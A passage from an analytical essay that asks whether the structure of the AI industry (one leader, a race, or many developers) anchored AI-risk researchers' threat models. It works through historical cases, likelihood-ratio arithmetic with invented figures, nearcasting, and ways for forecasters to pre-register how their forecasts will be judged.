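We can also use the invented example to guess how much damage the bias would do. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) gave 500 people signals of 16 different strengths about which of two equally likely states was true. People overreacted to weak signals, which should raise a 50% credence to less than 64%, and underreacted to stronger ones. By that standard, a competitive market is a weak signal against a singleton for the first forecaster, who would move from 50% to only 53%, and a strong one for the second, who would move from 50% to 73%.

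Augenblick and colleagues summarised the pattern in a curve:

perceived strength = 0.88 × S^0.76,

where S is the size of the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio. If the curve applies to the two forecasters, the first goes from 40% to 35.5% instead of 36.8%, and the second goes to 22% instead of 20%. These errors are tiny compared with the disagreement between the forecasters about what the market reveals. A researcher who follows AI news daily gets many weak signals, so small errors could add up, although Augenblick and colleagues also found that people react too little to the number of signals they receive.

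The pattern also appeared where people had money at stake. In sports betting and in options on the American stock market, prices moved too much when the outcome was far away and too little when it was close. Months before an option expired, the day's news was of almost no use in predicting the final price, but traders kept changing their minds anyway. Forecasts about superintelligence resemble the distant bets, unless one thinks superintelligence is very near.

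### The case that researchers learned from the market

Before 2022, researchers had to guess whether there would be a commercial race to build general AI. A forecaster who gave a race a 50% chance, and catastrophe a 10% chance if there was a race, would have put the danger from racing at 5%. Once the race had clearly begun, the same forecaster should have raised that to 10%, even without learning anything new about how races work. (These numbers are invented too.) Much of the rise in concern about races could be a rational update of this kind.

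Researchers also learned from the market that a large company would put off safety problems to launch a product, that employees and an investor could defeat a nonprofit board within days, and that followers usually caught up within a year. These facts remain useful even if the companies' positions change, because they concern how organisations act under pressure and how quickly knowledge spreads. They are the best support for the view that researchers were right to be influenced by the market.

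Rankings, such as the two-company lead that helped change Noah Smith's mind in his Noahpinion post, provide much weaker support because they can be out of date within months.

### The case that they anchored on it

AI forecasting shares the conditions under which people overreacted in the experiments. The horizon is long, the leader changes often, and the latest news is vivid. Augenblick and colleagues found that people made smaller errors as they gained experience with the task. Researchers who study existential catastrophes cannot gain such experience, because they will never be able to check a series of forecasts about them against outcomes.

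Anchored writers can also give good reasons for their views. By 2025 the same market offered respectable evidence both for one winner and for many, so a writer who started from a hunch shaped by the market could honestly find arguments for it.

But researchers disagreed with their contemporaries in both 2008 and 2025, even though people who look at the same market should anchor on the same thing. Even during the commercial race, experts in *Big Picture AI Safety* named takeover by a misaligned AI more often than any other scenario. Anchoring could still explain the disagreements if each researcher had noticed a different feature of the market, but then the theory would explain almost any opinion after the fact without predicting any.

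### The case that something else moved them

Technical change may have shaped both the market and the threat models, in which case the two would have changed together even if neither influenced the other. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* points out that less than a decade ago, training a language model took only a handful of graphics chips, which a university laboratory could afford. When researchers found that larger models worked better, training became expensive, and the frontier moved to a few companies. The same discovery gave people concerned about AI a reason to picture its developer as a large company instead of a lone inventor.

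Where researchers work may also affect which threat models they find plausible. Christiano wrote *What failure looks like* at OpenAI, Aschenbrenner drew on his time there, and Amodei runs one of the companies he wants to slow down. People inside a leading company can see unreleased models and how much AI speeds up the company's own work, so they may have better evidence than outsiders. But their colleagues, salaries and shares may make some dangers easier to discuss than others. Both effects come from the same job, so they are hard to separate.

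*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a sociological study by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, treats people who work on existential risk from AI as an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. It examines four of the community's activities: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. The study opens with an imaginary student who reads *Superintelligence* in a campus group, takes a job building language models, and reads safety papers on the community's forums in the evening. Members like this student bring the community's ideas into companies, universities and policy organisations.

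If a few prominent members of such a community conclude that the world is heading for a race, others can repeat the conclusion and cite one another, and a newcomer may mistake the repetition for independent agreement. Some insiders share this concern. When FAR AI asked its 17 interviewees what mistakes AI safety had made, common answers included insularity and too little independent thought. The interviewer also noted that many ideas are never written down and circulate over lunch at laboratories and shared offices, so published texts may show only part of how opinions spread.

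Money helped the community grow. Ahmed and colleagues describe how the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried paid for many of its organisations, research projects and media in 2022 through the FTX Future Fund, which dissolved when his exchange went bankrupt. Donors could have influenced which threat models people worked on by choosing whom to hire or fund. But the community survived the loss of this donor. Its attention turned to commercial races at about the same time, and ChatGPT is a more obvious cause of that shift than a change of funder.

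Writing for policymakers may also influence which threats researchers describe. *AI going rogue* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026), a review of the unstated assumptions behind existential AI risk, notes that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a prominent voice on these risks, was chosen in 2024 to chair a working group on the European Commission's code of practice for AI. A writer who hopes to persuade officials has a reason to describe dangers they can act on, such as a rival state or a handful of companies. *Superintelligence Strategy* and *Situational Awareness* both describe dangers of this kind. Officials can do much less about a scenario like Critch's production web, in which nobody in particular is responsible.

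Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* quotes a stronger claim, that the power, wealth and ideology of a few industrialists appear to limit what mainstream computer science publications can say. That might explain silence about corporate power in academic journals. But the claim fits the AI risk literature poorly, because many of its main texts appeared on blogs and forums, and several of those are about executives who seize control.

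These sociological explanations account for what the community has in common better than for its disagreements. Shared forums, donors and career paths can help explain why so many people came to take existential risk from AI seriously, but not why overlapping groups of readers and funders supported singleton, race and multipolar scenarios at the same time. Ahmed and colleagues describe how the community sustains itself, but that doesn't show why a given member changed a forecast.

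### The seven cases side by side

The table gives the dates of the main texts or events. "Fits" means the favoured scenario resembled the industry of its time and the industry featured prominently in the reasons for favouring it. It does not mean the researchers were wrong.

| Case | Industry | Favoured scenario | Reasons given | Best explanation | Market hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | No AI industry, only small scattered projects | One self-improving AI takes over, though Hanson disagreed | Recursion, human evolution, AI designs that cannot share knowledge | The debaters' intellectual training, with some anchoring on small projects | Resists |
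| 2013 | DeepMind has about 50 staff and no product | A singleton, perhaps after a race | Takeoff speed against lead time, game theory | Older general arguments, with lead times taken from the Cold War | Resists |
| 2015 | One feared leader, DeepMind, owned by Google | One company or person controls AGI | Google's resources, the danger of unchecked power | An older fear that the market directed at DeepMind, mixed with rivalry | Fits |
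| 2019 | A few laboratories at the front, dozens of small projects | Many AIs or companies gradually displace people | Automated research, measurable goals, competition among users of AI | Steady technical progress and older economic ideas | Resists |
| 2023 | A commercial race, then rivalry with China | Reckless companies, later rival states | Collective action problems, companies' conduct, the military value of a lead | Learning that a race had begun, plus greater salience | Fits |
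| 2025 | A few leaders, with a Chinese follower months behind | Four different scenarios | Different views of self-improvement and of human institutions | Those differing assumptions | Resists |
| 2026 | Three leaders and dozens of followers | A few people or companies gain control, alongside fear of losing control of AI | Faster AI research, high profits, models kept private | New technical evidence for Cotra, the market for Smith | Fits |

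Three cases fit and four resist, but a simple count is misleading. The likelihood-ratio test can also be applied to the market hypothesis itself. Say that if market structure largely determined threat models, the two would match in 80% of cases, and that otherwise they would match 40% of the time by coincidence. (These figures are again invented.) Three matches and four mismatches then give a ratio of

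(0.8/0.4)³ × (0.2/0.6)⁴ = 8/81 ≈ 0.10.

Someone who had thought the hypothesis as likely as not would now give it about 9%.

That result depends heavily on the 2008 and 2013 cases. There was no market for general AI in either year, so one could say that the hypothesis made no prediction and that neither case should count as a mismatch. With only the other five cases, the ratio is 8/9, and the credence falls only from 50% to 47%. The early cases are strong evidence that researchers did not need a market to think of singletons and races, but poor evidence about whether a market, once it exists, affects which of these ideas researchers find plausible.

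The cases fit a weaker version of the hypothesis better. If the market had a modest influence that raised the rate of matches from 40% to 50%, the seven cases would move a 50% credence to 49%, while the five later cases alone would move it to 58%. So few cases can count against a strong influence, but they provide little basis for distinguishing a modest influence from none.

Even these figures depend on the cases being independent, and they are not. Bostrom, Hendrycks, Kokotajlo and others appear in more than one case, and later authors had read the earlier work. The matches also depend partly on how the industry is described. The industry of 2026 could just as easily be described as matching a multipolar scenario, since dozens of companies were only months behind. A match is weaker evidence for a hypothesis if some match was almost certain to be found.

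The three cases that fit also differ in kind. In 2015 the market mostly influenced whom OpenAI's founders feared, and in 2023 it turned a possible race into an actual one. Only Smith's 2026 change of mind looks much like a forecast following the current ranking, but he gave at least one reason that did not depend on the ranking.

### Signs that would expose anchoring

The clearest sign of anchoring would be a view that reverses when the leader changes, without any new argument. For example, a writer might fear one company's monopoly in the winter, a crowded race in the summer, and a monopoly again the next winter, giving the same reasons each time. The leader changed nine times between March 2023 and August 2026, but none of the main authors in the seven cases reversed their views in this way. Kokotajlo withdrew an argument in 2019, but he did so because he had found a mistake in how he measured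 leads.

The release of o1-mini in September 2024 cut the number of developers close to the leader from seven to two overnight. The stated reason for any change in credence in a singleton that week matters as much as the size of the change. A large change would look like anchoring if it rested on the count, but would be more reasonable if it rested on the new training method, which was real news about how AI might improve.

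A survey could look for signs that researchers anchor on their first impressions. If they do, those who entered the field in 2015, when DeepMind seemed far ahead, should still predict a larger lead for the top developer than those who entered in the crowded market of 2024 do, even after both groups have read the same evidence. This difference would not prove anchoring, because people who enter a field at different times also differ in training and jobs.

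An experiment would test for anchoring more cleanly than a comparison of cases. Researchers could give all forecasters the same full data on the market, then randomly show each of them one of two accurate descriptions of it, one stressing the three leaders and the other the dozens of followers. They would then ask about a singleton in 2040. Since everyone would already have the full data, the choice of description should make no difference, and any gap between the two groups' average answers would measure how much the description had influenced them.

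Another sign of anchoring would be a forecast that doesn't change with the time horizon. Someone who expects three leading companies in 2027 may have good grounds, since the same three led in 2026. But if that person is just as confident that there will be exactly three in 2045, and doesn't explain what would keep others out, they are probably anchoring on today's number.

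## How forecasters can guard against anchoring on the present market

Some forecasters start from the present on purpose. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the funder Open Philanthropy, proposed "nearcasting". A nearcaster asks what people should do about transformative AI, meaning AI that greatly speeds up science and technology, if it arrives in a world much like today's. He took the name from nowcasting, in which election analysts estimate who would win if people voted today.

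The same action can help in one future and do harm in another, so someone who considers every possible future can hardly recommend anything. To get around this problem, Karnofsky fixed the details of his nearcast. In it, the leaders of an imaginary company, Magma, have good reason to think they could build transformative AI within about a year, with methods like those of 2022. Magma can hold a system back for 6 to 24 months to make it safer without a competitor deploying a similar, less safe one in the meantime.

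Because Karnofsky stated this assumption, readers can check it. It looks generous now, since one estimate put the best American companies at most about two months apart at the end of 2025. But he allowed that Magma might get its time from equally cautious competitors, and in 2026 the leading companies began to discuss slowing down together. He also argued that a nearcast is most accurate if transformative AI comes soon, which is when people would have the least time to prepare.

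However, the advice may be wrong if the industry changes first. Karnofsky pointed out that his assumptions imply a very sudden transition, because the world stays fairly ordinary until Magma is almost finished, and he expected the real transition to be less abrupt. He hoped people would repeat the exercise as the world changed and learn from the differences, but he didn't consider this a good feedback loop. Nobody can find out what Magma should have done, so forecasters can't check this advice as they would check a weather forecast the next day.

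Nearcasting is a reasonable way to plan for AI that comes soon. It becomes anchoring when forecasters treat the market they assumed as a forecast of the market in 2040. Forecasters who assume the same market can also disagree about how dangerous AI is. Two who extended Karnofsky's scenario put Magma's chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe at 25% and 56%.

### Two forecasts that started from the present

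*AI 2027* starts its scenario from the market of 2025. The AI Futures Project checked its own predictions for that year in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), which found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario had put the leader's American competitors three to nine months behind, but the grading put them zero to two months behind.

Anchoring didn't cause this miss, since someone who had assumed that 2025 would be like 2024 would have come closer. By Epoch AI's scores, the four leads that began in 2024 lasted between one and a little over four months. The present is often the best guide available for forecasts a few months ahead, and being determined to expect change can make them worse. A reader of the grading also objected that it doesn't name the leader, and that different companies now lead in different skills.

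The 65% figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. A plain average of all 15 numerical predictions gives 75%, but seven of them concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. AI Futures Project preferred to average by category because it was less sure what models would be able to do with a given amount of computing power. At 65% of the predicted pace, the takeoff that the story places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moves that range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. A later takeoff would leave more time for the gaps between companies to change.

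The forecasting company FutureSearch tried to predict which AI company would lead at the end of 2026. Its *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026* ranked five American companies from 1 to 5 on model quality, data, computing power, talent, and automation of their own research, "mostly based on the state of affairs today". Google had the best unweighted average rank at 2.0, followed by Anthropic at 2.6 and OpenAI at 2.8. But FutureSearch gave more weight to talent and research automation, and picked Anthropic to lead, with Google and OpenAI perhaps tied for second.

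The forecast doesn't give the weights, but the ranks show roughly what they must have been. If talent and automation each count w times as much as each of the other three, the companies' totals (lower is better) are

Anthropic 11 + 2w, Google 4 + 6w, OpenAI 10 + 4w.

Anthropic passes Google when w is above 1.75, and Google and OpenAI tie when w is 3. The pick therefore depended on the belief that automated research would soon matter much more than data or chips.

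With a few weeks of 2026 left, FutureSearch's pick looks right. In late October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was first on Artificial Analysis's index, and models from OpenAI and Google were tied at 53, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). By mid-November, newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI were first and second. But a random guess among the three companies would have had a one-in-three chance of being right, and FutureSearch gave no probabilities and didn't specify which ranking to judge its pick by.

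FutureSearch made a clearer mistake in choosing candidates than in ranking them. It considered no Chinese companies, but in October the second-place model, with 55, was Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot.

### Forecasting the industry and the danger separately

A forecaster can estimate what the industry will look like, then estimate the danger in each case. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) did this with the pace of progress. It asked a panel of AI experts for the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. For the period to 2100, the median expert gave 2% if progress to 2030 was slow and 10% if it was rapid. If those were the only two possibilities, someone who gave rapid progress a 25% chance would put the total at

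0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%,

and someone who gave it 50% would arrive at 6%.

Nobody seems to have published a similar set of forecasts for different market structures. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, from an earlier round of the same panel, covered company valuations, hiring and data centers, but its highlights include nothing on how many developers will lead.

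The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports a survey of more than 350 foreign policy experts about 2035. In the survey, 46% expected only two or three actors to be capable of developing frontier AI, and 54% expected the capability to spread to dozens of states and other actors. Hardly anyone chose the middle of the scale. The Council's *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* suggests that the first group expects better AI to keep requiring more data and computing power, while the second expects a breakthrough to make frontier models cheap. If so, the two groups disagree more about technology than about today's companies.

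The next table uses three structures. All the numbers are invented, but they add up to the 10% that the median AI expert gave for rapid progress.

| Industry when AI takes over AI research | Probability | Risk of catastrophe in that case | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dominant developer | 20% | 15% | 3.0% |
| A small leading group | 50% | 8% | 4.0% |
| Dozens of developers at the front | 30% | 10% | 3.0% |
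| Total | 100% | | 10.0% |

Now suppose that a financial crash lets the largest companies absorb their rivals, as Wheeler warned it might. The forecaster changes the three probabilities to 40%, 45% and 15%, and leaves the risks alone:

0.40 × 15% + 0.45 × 8% + 0.15 × 10% = 11.1%.

The total has risen by about a tenth, but the share from a dominant developer has gone from 30% to 54%. Changing only the structure forecast could not move the total below 8% or above 15%. Given these risks, news about the market should strongly affect which danger a researcher works on, but only slightly affect their overall level of worry. Someone whose overall fear doubled after the crash would have to explain why the risks themselves had changed.

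The risks depend on how the industry's structure came about. A leader may be ahead because export controls slowed its rivals, which leaves everyone more time before AI becomes dangerous. If it is ahead because its own AI sped up its research, there is less time, even if the lead in months is the same. A careful forecaster would list these cases separately.

Forecasting the industry's structure from its causes also helps. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimated that export controls made computing power about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies, which reportedly spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025. It predicted that China would stay three to six months behind. A forecast like this should change when the controls or Chinese chip production change, not every time a Chinese model does well on a leaderboard.

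### Starting from how long leads have lasted

When a new model jumps ahead, it is safer to start a forecast from how long earlier leaders stayed in front than from the new model's qualities. Epoch AI found that no model since GPT-4 had led its capabilities index for much more than three months. FutureSearch used a median lead of about seven weeks when it considered whether an open-weight model could spend 91 days in first place during 2027.

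Those figures are for single models, and a company can stay ahead by replacing its own leading model. Two of the nine company leads that began between March 2023 and December 2025 went unmatched for at least six months. One of them, OpenAI's with o3, is doubtful because xAI almost matched it much sooner. A forecaster asked whether a new leader will still be unmatched in six months could therefore start with a probability between 11% and 22%. The forecaster might raise that estimate if the company has a new training method that others can't easily copy.

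Nine cases is a small sample, and it is much more useful for forecasts about next summer than for forecasts about the industry once AI designs its own successors.

Extending a trend has its own risks. Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026), a half-joking post from about six months before that date, extrapolated the shrinking gap between open and closed models to zero on 3 December. Moonshot's second place in October showed that the gap had become small, but in November Anthropic's best model was ten points ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro on the same index.

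### Deciding in advance what would count

The panel's experts interpreted Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model differently. Some took it as a sign that AI had become dangerous enough for governments to start restricting releases. Others argued that voluntary restraint made government action less necessary. Both readings are reasonable, so a forecaster who hadn't chosen one beforehand could have used the event to support almost any view.

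Forecasters can guard against anchoring on the present market by writing down in advance how a forecast will be judged. In December 2024, when OpenAI was first on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* (2024) asked forecasters who would be first on 14 November 2025. The question specified the leaderboard, the column to read and how to break a tie.

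Precise wording can also exclude events that seem relevant. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The institute said this didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models.

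For the forecast of industry structure, someone might write in January: "I put the chance that one developer dominates at 20%. I will raise it to 30% if any company stays unmatched on two independent indexes for nine months, and lower it to 10% if an open-weight model holds first place for three months. I will change it by at most two points in response to other market news." Kimi K3.1 Pro's second place would not have met either condition. The conditions may still be poor, but others can see and dispute them.

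The Council on Foreign Relations asked its experts a similar question. More than 60% said that nationalizing a leading laboratory would concentrate frontier AI, and more than 65% said that a major open-source frontier release would spread it. More surprisingly, 43% thought a binding international treaty would concentrate frontier AI. The Council suggests that these experts may have been thinking of Cold War treaties that limited how many countries had nuclear weapons.

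Some forecasters also publish their results. State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its predictions from 2018 to 2025 and counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* discusses its prediction that a Chinese laboratory will overtake the American ones on a major leaderboard. *Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* (2026) assessed eight of Aschenbrenner's predictions and stated what evidence would reverse each verdict. It marked three as on track and one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong. The other four were open or too early to grade.

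The same notebook can record credence in one column and attention in another. Suppose that in the week of Moonshot's release, half of what a forecaster reads is about Chinese competition, up from a tenth the week before. If the forecaster's credence in a crowded frontier goes from 30% to 31%, nothing is wrong. If it rises to 45% whenever the topic fills the news and drops back afterward, the two columns will show that credence is following attention. Without the record, the forecaster would probably remember a good reason for each change and miss the pattern.

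### Plans for more than one market

Planners can sometimes prepare without knowing what the AI industry will look like. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026), a paper on European policy, describes four possible markets that differ in how interchangeable AI models become and how much capital it takes to build a competitive one.

| | Building a competitive model takes little capital | Building one takes a lot of capital |
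|---|---|---|
| **Models are interchangeable** | "Generic AI": many companies catch up, and models sell cheaply, like drugs after their patents expire | "Brent Crude AI": models are alike, as crude oil is, but only very large companies can produce them |
| **Models differ in important ways** | "Specialized Frontiers": different companies lead in different fields, thanks to their own data | "Big AI": each generation costs more, and a few giants stay ahead |

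According to Gahntz, only "Big AI" would justify the high valuations of the leading laboratories, but suppliers of chips and computing power do well in all four markets. Measures that make it easier to switch between cloud companies, rules that make products work together, and conditions on public spending on AI are therefore useful almost whatever happens.

*AI Preparedness*, from the European think tank CFG, used a similar method to compare more than forty policy options across five futures that varied in the speed of progress and the concentration of development. Evaluators scored each option, and CFG kept the twenty that did well across the futures. The urgency of some options depends on the future. Better access to capital, for example, is critical if a few companies dominate but less urgent if progress slows. Using AI to defend critical infrastructure against cyberattacks was among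 the most urgent options, and it would help against both criminals with an open-weight model and a hostile state.

A plan that is robust for one purpose can still do harm in other ways. Gahntz wants to keep wealth and power from concentrating in a few companies, but measures that help more developers reach the frontier could leave each of them less time for safety, as Bostrom argued about openness.

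A plan that works in every industry structure isn't always the best one. Suppose one plan cuts the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point in every structure, and another cuts it by five points if there is a dominant developer and does nothing otherwise. If the chance of a dominant developer is 20%, the plans are equally good, since 0.20 × 5 = 1. At 40%, the specialized plan is worth twice as much. CFG would probably have rejected that plan under its method, which prioritized options that perform well everywhere and are politically realistic. A government can reasonably choose that way for most of its budget, but it should look separately for cheap measures against the worst cases.

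### Whether precise numbers mislead

Numbers like these can make guesses look like measurements. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% if progress is slow, but nobody has the track record to tell 0.08% from 0.2%. The same panel did badly on a far easier question. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best model to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. That score was also less exact than it looked because, as a commenter pointed out, it meant five problems out of 15.

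People can also forget what a number measures. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* argues that an earlier report from the panel presented one figure as the probability of rapid progress, when the question had asked what share of panelists would choose "rapid" in 2030. The two can be very different. Someone who is certain that 30% of the panel will choose "rapid" may think there is no chance that a majority will. Readers could make the same mistake with the foreign policy survey, in which 54% of experts expected frontier AI to spread. That doesn't mean the experts gave it a 54% chance.

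Avoiding numbers would leave the uncertainty in place and make it harder to see. The the claim that "concentration makes catastrophe more likely" depends on how risky a dominant developer would be, but it leaves that assumption unstated. In the worked example, the crash raised the total from 10.0% to 11.1% because the forecaster gave a dominant developer a 15% risk. If that risk were 30%, the same crash would raise the total from 13.0% to 17.1%. If it were 7.5%, the total would fall from 8.5% to 8.1%, so concentration would make catastrophe slightly less likely. Nobody knows which of these figures is closest, so the 11.1% is nearly useless on its own. The table is more useful because other people can replace the 15% with their own figure and see whether they reach the same conclusion.
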